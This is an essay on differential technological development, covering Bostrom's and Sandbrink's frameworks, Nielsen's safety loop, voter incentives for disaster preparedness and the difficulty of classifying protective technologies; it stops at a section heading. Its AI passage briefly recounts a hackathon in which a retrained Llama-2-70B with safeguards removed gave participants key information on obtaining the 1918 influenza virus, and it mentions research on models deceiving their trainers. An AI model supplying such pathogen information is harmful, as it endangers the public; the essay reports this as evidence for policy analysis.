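# Institutional incentives for differential technological development

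## What is differential technological development?

Differential technological development (DTD) is a strategy for reducing the dangers of new technology by influencing the order in which technologies arrive. Its supporters want protective technologies, meaning any that lower the risk from another technology, to arrive before the hazardous ones they guard against or to replace them. They apply the idea mostly to engineered viruses and artificial intelligence, but the clearest current example comes from cryptography.

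Most of the encryption that protects bank transfers, medical records and state secrets relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any useful time. A large enough quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to calculate, could solve them. The US standards agency NIST has already finalised its first three standards for encryption that should withstand a quantum attack, although no quantum computer that large existed when the internet company Cloudflare set out its migration plans in 2026.

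A quantum-resistant encryption standard protects nobody until servers, phones and payment systems adopt it. They need to do so well before quantum computers can break current encryption, because an adversary can copy encrypted files today and read them once the hardware matures, as Quartz (2026) explained in a report on how far the switch has fallen behind schedule. If such a computer arrives in ten years, a file that must stay secret for fifteen is already exposed. An executive order of 22 June 2026 (EO 14412; Federal Register, 2026) gives US agencies until the end of 2030 to protect key establishment (the step in which two machines agree on a secret key) in their most important systems, excluding national security systems. They have until the end of 2031 for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Google's *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear* set an earlier target,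 2029, for the company's own switch. The digital rights group EFF traced that date to two new papers that marked a big jump in the technology. President Trump signed a separate order on quantum technology the same day as the encryption order, according to the law firm Wiley's *The Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation* (2026). The US government is therefore working on both the hazard and the defence, and it matters a good deal which is ready first.

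### Bostrom's two definitions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the strategy its name. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he proposed to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and speed up beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". He was writing about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's prospects. Much of his worry concerned nanotechnology, where he wanted defences in place before many independent powers could build self-replicating weapons. In biotechnology he wanted more vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and diagnostics, and as long a delay as possible for biological weapons. If a technology helps attackers and defenders equally, he considered it neutral for security unless a country "we identify as responsible" develops it.

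Seventeen years later, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) restated the principle as slowing "the development of dangerous and harmful technologies", especially those that raise existential risk, and accelerating beneficial ones, especially those that reduce existential risks "posed by nature or by other technologies".

The most important change is from "implementation" to "development". Read strictly, the 2002 wording allows a laboratory to invent a hazardous technique as long as nobody uses it, while the 2019 wording also covers research, and therefore the people who fund it. The 2002 paper already discussed the sequence in which technologies are developed, so the change is smaller than it looks. The later definition also includes natural dangers, so a vaccine against an ordinary pandemic can qualify. In 2019 Bostrom also applied the principle to technologies that could devastate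 a civilisation without ending it. One of his examples is laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium that could make bomb material cheaper and easier to produce in a small plant. He would discourage research into it because slightly cheaper nuclear power could hardly make up for making bomb material easier to produce.

In 2019 he also stated the strategy's limits more plainly. If protection cannot come before the danger, the next best outcome is a gap short enough for "other countermeasures (or luck)" to carry people through. For some dangers the gap may never close, because protection is much harder to build than the weapon, or because attackers keep the advantage however far technology advances. For those dangers, DTD provides time, but other measures must follow.

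### From bans to timing

A more obvious policy would be to ban dangerous technologies outright. Bostrom's doubts about bans fit with his technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". Anders Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* gives historical examples that support the conjecture. Leonardo da Vinci imagined flight by airscrew centuries before the helicopter, and Charles Babbage conceived a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, though engineers had built most of it only by 1991. The conjecture is about capabilities, not particular machines. There are far too many possible machines to build them all, but an advanced civilisation should be able to do anything significant that technology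 permits, if somebody in it wants to.

A single actor can defeat a ban. Sandberg points to the unilateralist's curse, a problem that arises when one actor is enough to bring about an outcome for everyone. Suppose that *n* groups could each release a harmful technology, and that each has an independent probability *p* of wrongly judging it safe. The probability that at least one releases it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1%, that probability is 63% for a hundred groups and 95% for three hundred. The same effect can help protective projects. If ten funders each have an independent 20% chance of seeing the merit of a good defence, the chance that at least one pays for it is 89%. This estimate is too high because real funders copy each other and one backer may not provide enough money. Still, enough willing people can build a vaccine without the universal compliance that a ban requires.

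Scientists sometimes draw a different lesson from the conjecture, that cutting a technology's funding is futile because someone will develop it anyway. In passages from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, collected in the online primer *Differential technological development*, Bostrom replied that the same logic would make extra funding futile too, yet researchers almost never object to extra funding. He added that it also matters "when it is developed, by whom, and in what context". Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. Had the same inventions come in the opposite order, the New World might have escaped its great epidemics.

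Some technologies cannot be developed until others exist. A telescope needs clear glass, and an aeroplane needs an engine that is powerful for its weight. But many technologies develop slowly and independently of one another, and some are known to be possible for decades before anyone invests in them. Quantum-resistant encryption, for example, runs on ordinary computers, so cryptographers could develop it without waiting for quantum computers.

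Bans can still be worthwhile. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) finds Bostrom's 2002 paper too dismissive of bans, and compares them to the locks on his house, which are worth having even though they would not stop a determined burglar. He seems right, because an imperfectly enforced ban still delays a dangerous technology, and delay is half of the strategy. Bostrom himself allowed that how many violations are tolerable depends on the hazard. A few violations of the rules on ozone-destroying chemicals do limited harm, while a single release of a self-replicating weapon could end humanity. The conjecture is about the very long run, so no one can test it on the timescale of a government or a research programme. DTD does not depend on it, because if some dangerous technologies would never arrive, slowing them becomes more attractive and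 building defences early does no harm.

### Three kinds of protective technology

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs et al., 2022) turned the principle into something that funders and regulators could use. It focused on how one technology changes the risk from another, whereas Bostrom had sorted technologies into dangerous and beneficial. The user starts from a specific risk, considers all the technologies that raise or lower it, and looks for those whose timing somebody can change. Sandberg, one of the five authors, summarizes this in his chapter as "Leverage risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing". The group proposed it as one method within responsible innovation, the wider practice of anticipating and shaping what research does to society. The options it generates then need a fuller assessment. Sandbrink et al. (2024) published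 the final version as *Risk-sensitive innovation* and renamed the approach to match.

Technologies that reduce risk can be divided into three kinds. A safety technology modifies the risky technology itself, as carbon capture does when it reduces the carbon dioxide a coal plant releases. A defensive technology leaves the hazard as it is and limits the damage, as a vaccine does against an engineered pathogen. A substitute technology provides the same benefit at lower risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal. The label depends on which hazard is being considered. For example, quantum-resistant encryption is a substitute for older encryption but a defensive technology against quantum computers.

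The kinds also differ in whose cooperation they need, which matters a great deal for incentives. The owner of a hazardous technology has to fit the safety device, and may not want to. In the 1960s the United States began putting coded locks on its nuclear weapons. Sandberg recounts that the armed forces resented the locks, were years late installing them, and may have set the codes to all zeros. People at risk can adopt a defence without the attacker's cooperation. A substitute has to win over the hazardous technology's customers, usually on price. Solar power is doing this. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total shipped, and at that rate ten doublings cut the price to about a ninth.

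Sandbrink and colleagues' leading evidence that managing the timing of technologies can work is low-emission energy. It is good evidence, but energy is a favourable case. The harm from fossil fuels builds up over decades and scientists can measure it, and the substitutes produce electricity, which people already buy. An engineered pathogen would allow much less time to respond, and few people will pay for a defence against something that has never happened. The framework requires that people can foresee a technology's effects and alter its timing. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude only that both are "sometimes viable", and critics doubt that anyone can reliably tell protective from hazardous technologies in advance.

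### Power and liberal values

Bostrom's principle does not specify who should control protective technologies. His 2002 list of technologies worth promoting included surveillance, so a government could follow the principle and still become a police state.

Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, fills that gap in *d/acc*. The name stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means building technologies that favour defence over attack without giving more power to a central authority. He imagines pocket devices that detect a new virus in the air, and open-source vaccine instructions that any modern medical facility could follow. He argues that each part of the combination is needed. Without the preference for defence, decentralised technology makes attack easy, which sooner or later leads to a catastrophe or a strongman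 who offers protection from one. Without decentralisation, the centre can become the danger. Buterin's examples include government-funded experiments on viruses, which he thinks may have caused the Covid pandemic. Without acceleration, people lose the benefits of growth, and whoever cheats on the slowdown gets ahead. d/acc thus adds a condition on the distribution of power to Bostrom's idea, but it has less to offer on how to slow dangerous technologies. Buterin says the most compelling criticism of his original essay came from AI safety researchers, who argued that if superintelligent AI is only a few years off, building defences will not be enough.

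In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) builds a similar condition into a definition. He extends the "alignment problem", a term from AI research, to the problem of aligning a whole civilisation so that it "ensures" DTD while keeping its liberal values. In his 2023 notes, he wrote about aligning the values and institutions of a liberal society, explicitly including the market, with DTD. In January 2024 he wanted a society that "strongly prioritizes" DTD. He had considered "absolutely" instead of "strongly", but suspected that this would lead to a culture so devoted to safety that it harmed itself in the long run. By December he was using "ensures", which seems at least as strong as "absolutely".

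In AI research, alignment usually means making a system do what its user intends within limits that society broadly accepts. Nielsen thinks such work may be necessary but expects it to be far from sufficient. An obedient system would help whoever controls it, and he asks what it would do for a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that in the 1980s and 1990s sought weapons to kill nearly all of humanity. Building one safe system also does not stop other people from building unsafe ones. As evidence, he cites a hackathon run by the biologist Kevin Esvelt's group, in which participants used openly malicious prompts to ask the language model Llama-2-70B how to obtain and release the 1918 influenza virus. The ordinary version typically refused, but a version retrained to remove its safeguards gave some participants nearly all the key information. Nielsen grants that they might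 have found it elsewhere, though more slowly, so the exercise is better evidence of how easily safeguards can be removed than of how much danger the model added. Elsewhere, he calls deep understanding of reality "intrinsically dual use", meaning that it can be used for both protection and harm, however well any one AI system behaves.

In Nielsen's version of the alignment problem, a civilisation has to keep supplying enough safety for each new technology, whether it comes from AI, biology or a field nobody has explored yet. This work has no end point, whereas an AI company can test whether its model behaves. He argues that solving his version would also solve the usual one, since successful work on AI alignment is itself a case of DTD. That follows, but mainly because his definition is so demanding, and it doesn't provide a method. He concedes that it leaves open how much priority DTD should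 have, which liberal values are non-negotiable, and which technologies count. The definition is useful because it directs attention to institutions and what they reward. In his example, joining an AI start-up is certainly in a person's own interest but may be against civilisation's.

### Four terms from economics

Economists have long studied gaps between private reward and common benefit. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. When a driver buys petrol, both the driver and the station gain, but people nearby breathe the exhaust. Protection often has positive externalities. For example, a person who takes a vaccine may also protect neighbours who pay nothing for it.

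A public good benefits everyone whether or not they pay. Each person can let others pay for it, so markets supply too little. The end of an epidemic is a public good, but a dose of vaccine is not, because the seller can withhold it from people who don't pay. In 2002, Bostrom described reducing existential risk as a global public good, which gives even countries a reason to wait for others to act.

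Governments and donors can cover part of the shortfall with push or pull funding. Push funding, such as a grant, pays for research before results exist. The funder has to choose whom to back and loses the money if the work fails. Pull funding, such as a prize or a commitment to buy a future vaccine, promises money for results. The researchers bear the cost of failure, and the funder has to describe in advance something that nobody has yet made. The American encryption order of June 2026 includes a measure similar to pull funding. It directs procurement officials to propose a rule requiring covered federal contractors to meet the new standards by the end of 2030. The order offers no prize, but a firm selling compliant products can expect customers.

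## Why is too little protective technology built?

Companies build protective technology when customers will pay for it, and governments pay for some of the rest. Both do best against dangers that people have seen recently. Differential technological development is mostly about dangers that are rare, slow or entirely new, so neither reliably supplies enough protection.

### The safety loop

In what Nielsen calls a safety loop, harm or the expectation of harm leads a society to supply more safety. His example is the de Havilland Comet, the world's first commercial jet aircraft. By his account, three Comets crashed in the first year, sales never recovered, and the company discontinued the aircraft. Other manufacturers learned from the crashes how to build much safer jets. A manufacturer protects its own profits by protecting passengers when, as in this case, passengers bear the risk themselves,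 crashes are highly visible, and airlines can buy a different aircraft.

The expectation of harm is often enough to make companies build safe products. Food and toy companies know that a disaster would hurt their sales, so most of their products are fairly safe before anyone buys them. Nielsen notes that regulators often help. They certainly do in aviation, so pressure from customers does not fully explain why modern airlines are safe.

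The loop works badly when buyers don't suffer the harm or can't see it. Sometimes the harm falls on third parties. Leaded petrol helped the driver's engine run smoothly, while people near the road breathed the lead. Sometimes the harm comes long after the sale, as with asbestos, which fireproofed buildings well but causes cancers that usually take decades to appear. It may also be too diffuse to measure. An app that collects more personal data than it needs does each user little noticeable harm, and nobody can easily put a price on the total. Sometimes nobody owns the damaged thing. Refrigerator makers replaced ammonia, which leaked and killed people, with CFCs. These damaged the ozone layer, which had no owner to sue the makers.

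Nielsen thinks it is too simple to call all of these externalities, as economists often do, and he seems right, because some of the harm falls on the buyer. People who eat too much added sugar mostly damage their own health, but so gradually that the food industry has little reason to protect them. He uses the term "the non-market part of safety" for safety that no firm has a short-term commercial reason to supply. Seat belts were once an example. They protect car buyers, yet many car companies spent years opposing laws that required them.

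Societies have sometimes created incentives for protection by other means, such as clean air laws and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Nielsen observes that in such cases, the worse people expected the threat to be, the better they responded. That is encouraging, but it means people first have to agree that there is a threat. Companies that profit from a product have a reason to encourage doubt about its dangers, which is easiest when the disaster in question has never happened.

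### What a developer can earn

A vaccine against a rare pandemic shows how large the gap can be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineered pandemic has a 1% chance of starting each year and would cost the world $10 trillion. A company could spend $3 billion to develop a vaccine that would prevent a fifth of the damage, or $2 trillion. If the pandemic came, the company would sell a billion doses at a profit of $10 each, making $10 billion. The vaccine's patent would last 20 years.

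The expected number of pandemics in that time is 20 × 0.01 = 0.2, so the vaccine's expected value to the world is 0.2 × $2 trillion = $400 billion, over 130 times what it costs to develop. The company can expect to earn only 0.2 × $10 billion = $2 billion, $1 billion less than it spent. There is also an 82% chance (0.99^20) that no pandemic comes and the company earns nothing. Investors who want a return of 10% a year would value those expected profits at only about $0.85 billion today.

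The company could try to charge more. It would break even at a profit of $15 a dose, before any return to investors, and each dose prevents an average of $2,000 of damage. But it would have to bet $3 billion that governments would let it charge that much during an emergency, rather than force the price down or let other firms copy the vaccine. Buyers would also be unlikely to pay extra for the protection their neighbours get.

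Investors have even less reason to fund a vaccine against a rarer disaster. If the annual chance of the disaster is 0.1%, the vaccine is still worth $40 billion to the world, but the company needs a profit of $150 a dose to break even.

The company in the example at least has a product to sell, whereas many defences, such as an early-warning system for outbreaks, are public goods. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), Nielsen agreed with Buterin that people who simply maximise profit will not develop the right mix of technologies.

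### Why governments don't fill the gap

A government could pay the $3 billion itself, but it may prefer to wait for other countries to act. It would also have to pay before the next election, while any benefit would probably come afterwards. Even if the defence works, voters won't see the disaster it prevented.

The best-known evidence on how voters respond comes from natural disasters in the United States. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal spending with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 across the country's 3,141 counties, excluding Alaska. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and hurricane planning. They measured changes within each county and removed nationwide swings, so that a county that always votes Republican, or always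 floods, would not distort the result.

Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded spending on disaster relief. Raising it from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 spent. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote, and the difference between the two effects was statistically significant.

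Federal disaster spending fits this pattern. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, in 2008 dollars. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented $7.37 of damage within a single election cycle, and about $15 in total after allowing for interest and wear. Both estimates are rough. The standard error implies a 95% range of about $1.60 to $13 for the first, though even the low end exceeds the dollar spent. That estimate is also an average over projects the government chose to fund, so the next project might save less. The US Chamber of Commerce puts the saving at $13 per dollar, according to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026).

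Voters may ignore preparedness spending, even though it is such a good investment, because almost all of it is shared. Disaster relief won votes only when the government paid it directly to individuals, and shared relief, such as clearing debris from a town, won none. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward protection that they received personally. A short memory doesn't seem to explain their indifference, since relief in the final year before an election had about the same effect as relief over three years. Nor does the problem seem to be that projects outlast the president who started them, because voters also ignored projects that began and ended within one term.

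Healy and Malhotra's study may overstate how many votes relief wins, because presidents don't hand it out at random. Counties that had voted more strongly for the president's party received more of it. Healy and Malhotra controlled for the previous vote, but a president might also send money to places that are already moving towards his party. That would not explain why preparedness spending won no votes, though it would mean the gap between the two is smaller than the study found.

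Governments do act after highly visible disasters. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64% of California voters approved a measure that provided $4.1 billion for flood control. Many of them lived far from the area at risk, and experts had been warning about its levees before the hurricane. Healy and Malhotra also mention the large sums spent on airport security after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which they think may have been excessive. But public concern fades. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters ranked flood protection as their top concern. The two questions were not quite the same, but the difference is very large. Politics therefore has its own safety loop, which depends on recent, visible harm, as the market's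 does.

### Do voters really not want protection?

Later research suggests that many voters do want disaster prevention. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, in which 69% said the government should prioritise prevention and 20% said relief. Majorities of Republicans and of people who distrust the government also chose prevention. A second survey in 2023, when Covid was less prominent, found the same preference.

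The respondents also rated an imaginary governor running for re-election. In some versions the governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief, and in others the governor had declined to. Spending more on prevention increased the governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief did. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 points for relief.

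People can easily say in a survey that they support a tax rise, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found 11 referendums on disaster preparedness that state legislatures had put on general election ballots between 1990 and 2022. Voters passed 82% of them, against 75% of all the referendums that legislatures put on such ballots in a similar period. With only 11 cases, the difference means little, but the results suggest that preparedness is about as popular as other things legislatures ask voters to approve. Some of the votes followed disasters, and politicians may have timed them that way. One was on California's 2006 flood measure. Healy and Malhotra treat it as a result of Katrina, while Gilens and colleagues cite it as evidence that people vote as they tell pollsters they will, and both may well be right.

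The study's candidates were hypothetical, and the real votes it examined were on ballot measures. It therefore doesn't establish that Americans vote for candidates who put prevention ahead of relief, although Georgia Tech, where one of the three researchers works, reports that they do.

The simplest way to reconcile the two studies is that voters want protection but seldom hear about it. The survey told people exactly what the governor had done, but in a real campaign, relief arrives during a major news story, while a levee that holds gets little attention. Gilens and colleagues favour this explanation, and cite evidence that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than preparedness. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* similarly reports, from a national survey experiment, that the public is equally interested in both. Hartmann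 (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief Over Preparedness?*, proposes instead that people value preparedness when it works but doubt that it will. If he is right, publicity would help only when it came with evidence of results.

Two studies of elections suggest that protection can win votes under some conditions. *Voters Can Reward Climate Adaptation Policy* (Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez, 2025) examined a Mexico City programme that helped households withstand water shortages. The party that ran it did better in neighbourhoods with the programme than in similar ones without it. Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez suggest this was because households relied less on inadequate water sources, so people could notice the benefit at home. *Voter Responses to Climate Adaptation in High-Risk Communities* found no overall gain for incumbents in California after the state temporarily stopped insurers from dropping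 homeowners in areas exposed to wildfire, though incumbents gained modestly where insurance problems had been limited.

None of this evidence is directly about research into new protective technologies. The preparedness spending in the American study went on things like flood defences, training and planning for familiar hazards. A vaccine against a pathogen that nobody has made yet is harder to notice than a levee and gives households no benefit until that pathogen exists, so I expect politicians would get even less credit for it.

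### Safety that sells AI

Nielsen thinks AI companies supply safety in the same uneven way. They have a commercial reason to build models that do what users ask and don't produce offensive or embarrassing answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers, helps with this. Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles, also helps. He counts both as examples of the safety loop, and accepts that they may be necessary for long-run safety.

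He worries that they also speed up development. A better-behaved model attracts customers and reassures governments and journalists, and the revenue helps pay for a more powerful successor. That successor may have dangerous abilities that no customer has noticed. Other people can still build unsafe systems, and no company earns much by preventing that. A company's work on making its own models behave can therefore make the danger arrive sooner without making society any better prepared for it.

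Good intentions inside the companies don't reassure him. He argues that the companies that grow fastest will come to dominate, so safety work that helps growth will expand and work that hinders it will shrink, whatever the chief executive wants. He expects that safety researchers who join these companies will make the world safer only where that suits the business.

The claim about speed is plausible, but nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without these techniques. The two kinds of safety also overlap. For example, training a model to refuse questions about making a virus protects both the company's reputation and people who will never use the product.

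Companies can reply that they fund safety work with no clear commercial return. For example, leading developers publish research on how models might deceive the people who train them, which competitors can use for free and which does little to promote the developers' own products. Such work is evidence against a strict version of Nielsen's claim, that companies supply only the safety that helps them sell products. The weaker version, that they supply too little of other safety work, could still be true, but judging it would require knowing how much they spend on that work.

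There is little public evidence from 2025 and 2026 on how much safety work AI companies do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for selling shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. It had also committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. These figures suggest that Anthropic could afford a great deal of unprofitable safety work, but they don't show how much it does. Even a published total for safety spending would be hard to interpret, since a company could count ordinary product testing as safety, and the same chips can run safety experiments or serve paying customers.

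Mowshowitz, who writes regularly about AI, thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to "pay real costs for safety". If he is right, the company may be more willing to give up profit than it tells investors, which would count against Nielsen's prediction. But if Anthropic hides that willingness from investors, it is presumably under the pressure Nielsen describes. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators working inside the company whatever its competitors do, but will slow its development only if the whole industry does. It is unlikely to lose many customers by accepting evaluators, but could lose a great many by slowing down alone.

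## Can protective and hazardous technologies be told apart in advance?

A tax credit for protective technology needs a legal definition of the term, and grants, prizes and bans need something similar. Once money depends on the definition, companies will describe as much of their work as they can as protective. An AI company, for example, could count ordinary product testing as safety work. Too loose a definition would leave the public paying for hazardous technology, but tightening it too much would deny funding to useful defences.

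Some technologies are easy to classify. Sandberg calls solar power roughly positive and a new long-lived environmental poison roughly negative. Nielsen gives aircraft safety engineering and flame-retardant building materials as clear cases of DTD. The second example is less clear than it seems, because asbestos was a flame-retardant building material.

### Nielsen's disputed cases

Nielsen also lists five technologies that well-informed people classify in opposite ways, often insisting that the answer is obvious. One is a second-strike capability, a nuclear force that can survive an attack and retaliate. It can devastate a country, yet its purpose is to deter anyone from starting a nuclear war. Nielsen thinks whether it is protective or hazardous may depend on the owning country's institutions, military doctrine and foreign relations, and on how easily it could use the same weapons to strike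 first.

Many analysts thought Ronald Reagan's proposed "Star Wars" shield against long-range missiles would make nuclear war more likely, even though it sounds purely defensive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Soviet Union had 1,000 warheads and the shield stopped 90% of them. If the Soviet Union attacked first, 100 warheads would get through. If the United States attacked first and destroyed 900 warheads on the ground, the shield would face only 100 and let through 10. An imperfect shield is therefore most useful when its owner strikes first, which gives the other side a reason to fear it.

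A brain-computer interface connects a person's brain directly to a machine. Some people consider it protective because it might strengthen human thinking and put people on a more equal footing with future superintelligent AI. Others point out that a company or government could use it to influence or even dominate the user. Whether it protects or harms people depends largely on who controls it. Superintelligent AI doesn't exist yet, so nobody can measure how much protection the interface would give against it.

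Nielsen thinks vaccines are protective on balance, but he can imagine a government vaccinating its own people before launching a biological attack and denying the vaccine to everyone else. The same vaccine would protect the world if everyone could get it. A funder can remove much of the ambiguity in this case by setting conditions on the money, for example by requiring the developer to publish the recipe or license it widely.

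The last case is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, for example by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. Some people see it as a defence against global warming. The climate scientist Alan Robock has warned that it could disrupt the Indian monsoon and threaten the food supply of a large part of humanity. Nielsen cites Bostrom as treating it as obviously offensive, but the passage Nielsen quotes opposes only forms that would let "random individuals" drastically change the climate. Limiting deployment to governments would address Bostrom's objection, which is about how many people could use the technology, but not Robock's, because the harms he warns of could occur no matter who used it.

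Classifications also change with time. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom recommended developing superintelligence early, partly because it could speed up defences against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now call this differential technological development, and he notes that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. He wonders how much such classifications simply reflect the danger people hear most about, which in 2002 was more often nanotechnology than AI.

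In most of these disputes, people agree about what the device does but disagree about who will own it and how others will react. A list of approved designs can't address those disagreements, although conditions on access and use can partly address them.

### The Collingridge dilemma

A funder can avoid these arguments by waiting to see what a technology does, but the technology becomes harder to change in the meantime. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in 1980. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what effects it will have. By the time they know, factories, jobs, laws and habits depend on it.

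*Do not only apply precaution afterwards*, from the Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch institute that studies the social effects of technology, uses plastic as an example. Plastic is light, cheaper than metal and easy to mould. It is now difficult to phase out because so many production chains rely on it. The institute suggests that governments could have acted on early uncertainties by encouraging young plastics companies to do more research on biodegradable materials. But few people would have pressed governments to do this because, as Sandberg notes, those with a stake in a technology are rarely aware of it when they could influence it most.

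People often recognize a technology's harms late. *Towards innovation democracy?* (Stirling, 2014) lists asbestos, benzene, thalidomide, leaded petrol, CFCs and many pesticides among the innovations that proved misguided. Stirling argues that delay in recognizing the harm damaged health and the environment, and left firms and whole economies committed to an inferior path. But his list contains only technologies that turned out badly, so it can't show how often early alarm would have stopped something useful.

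Collingridge proposed favoring technologies that people can easily correct or abandon. This requires less foresight, because a funder only has to ask how hard it would be to undo a mistake. For example, an office that regrets buying air filters can switch them off. Sandberg mentions proposals for self-spreading vaccines for wild animals. Nobody could recall such a vaccine once it was released, and Sandberg suggests that one delivered without a live virus could achieve the same end with less risk.

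### When does anticipation work?

Experts looking for a military use can still miss it. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. According to Sandberg, he heard that the work had no significant military or economic value, and the military censors saw no reason to block its publication. American engineers translated his book and used it in the US stealth bomber project.

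Sandberg doesn't conclude that foresight is hopeless. He thinks it is generally easier under any of three conditions:

- The risk follows from a defining feature of the technology. Physicists could tell long before anyone built a nuclear weapon that it would be far more destructive than a conventional one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Experiments that make a dangerous pathogen more transmissible carry an obvious risk of accident and misuse for the same kind of reason.
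- Progress is incremental. Earlier language software already showed how large language models might help with scams and disinformation. The steady fall in the cost of reading DNA implies that people will eventually find it almost impossible to keep their genomes private.
- The technology spreads slowly or unevenly. Engineers had time to study car crashes and develop safer cars.

Ufimtsev's research met none of these conditions. His theory of how surfaces scatter radio waves had no obviously dangerous feature, and there was no earlier stealth aircraft to extrapolate from.

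Slow diffusion is the weakest of the three. It helped with cars because a crash causes harm immediately. Asbestos and leaded petrol also spread over decades, but their harm was delayed or hard to trace, so people recognised it late. Observation is even less useful against a disaster that might happen only once. For the most extreme dangers, a funder has to rely mainly on defining features and steady trends.

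Sandberg adds that a protective technology is easier to judge when its effects are direct. It should act on the cause of the problem, produce results that people can assess without much controversy, and improve on an existing technical core. Quantum-resistant encryption does well on all three criteria, while brain-computer interfaces do badly, at least as a defence against superintelligence. General-purpose technologies, including AI as a whole, are hard to judge because they have many indirect effects, both good and bad.

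Sandberg observes that people often disagree about whether a technology is good or bad, but less about what would make it safer. A government can pay for better screening of DNA orders without deciding whether synthetic biology is good for the world. A workable rule would therefore reward measurable reductions in a named hazard, rather than any technology labelled "protective". This rule would still leave out defences whose benefits nobody can measure until a disaster happens.

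### Institutions that could make the judgement

Someone has to apply the rule and change it when the evidence changes. Nielsen wants regular re-evaluation by independent people with different points of view. A technology assessment office can provide some of this by reassessing a technology as it develops. The US Congress created an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise its members, then closed it in 1995 by cutting off its funding. So who controls such a body matters as well as its expertise.

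Stirling would not expect even a well-protected office to produce a definitive ranking. He argues that there is no single "evidence based" way to calculate how much to spend on each possible path of innovation, because each has different advantages under different values and assumptions. He recommends comparing several paths and including several perspectives on each. This is sensible advice for a parliament, but a tax authority eventually has to give a yes-or-no answer. Governments could write firm rules where the perspectives agree and fund only small, reversible projects where they don't.

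Funders can also pay for criticism. The Rathenau Instituut notes that researchers often have no interest in being open about the uncertain risks of their own work. NanoNext, a Dutch nanotechnology programme, therefore included compulsory research on risk and technology assessment. The institute gives no evidence that this changed the programme's other projects. In another case it describes, outside criticism did have an effect, as regulators banned three neonicotinoid insecticides only after scientists and civil society groups had demonstrated flaws in the earlier risk assessments.

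The institute's simplest proposal is to make solving a social problem the main goal of research programmes, which it expects would reduce unforeseen risks. This seems too hopeful, because the CFCs that replaced ammonia in refrigerators solved a serious problem and still damaged the ozone layer.

An ethics review can require researchers to consider such effects before they receive any money. Ordinary university review boards protect the people who take part in a study, and under US rules they should not consider the long-range effects of applying its results. Stanford University created an Ethics and Society Review to fill this gap. Applicants for certain grants describe the risks their project poses to society and how they would reduce them, and a panel from several disciplines responds. Applicants receive the grant only after they complete the process. Bernstein and colleagues (2021), in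 *Ethics and Society Review*, reported that the panel handled 41 proposals for AI research in its first year. Of the researchers surveyed, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again.

These are good results for a procedure that academics might have resented. However, they rely on what researchers told the people running the review, and they don't show that any project became less dangerous. A review at this stage catches work while it is still easy to change, but according to Collingridge, this is also when people know least about the effects. Such a review would probably not have caught Ufimtsev's theory.

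Nielsen also asks whether prediction markets could help. In such a market, traders buy contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests a probability of about 30%. The contract needs an outcome that somebody can check. Nobody can check whether a technology reduced the risk of a pandemic, because that would require observing a world in which it was never built. Long delays also distort the price. A trader who could earn 5% a year elsewhere would pay only about 11 cents for a 30% chance of $1 in twenty years, and nobody would be alive to collect on a bet that humanity will die out. Markets should do better on nearer questions, such as whether the cost of making long strands of DNA will fall below a given price by 2030. A regulator could use these forecasts to follow a hazard, but not to decide which defence to fund.

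### How good is expert judgement?

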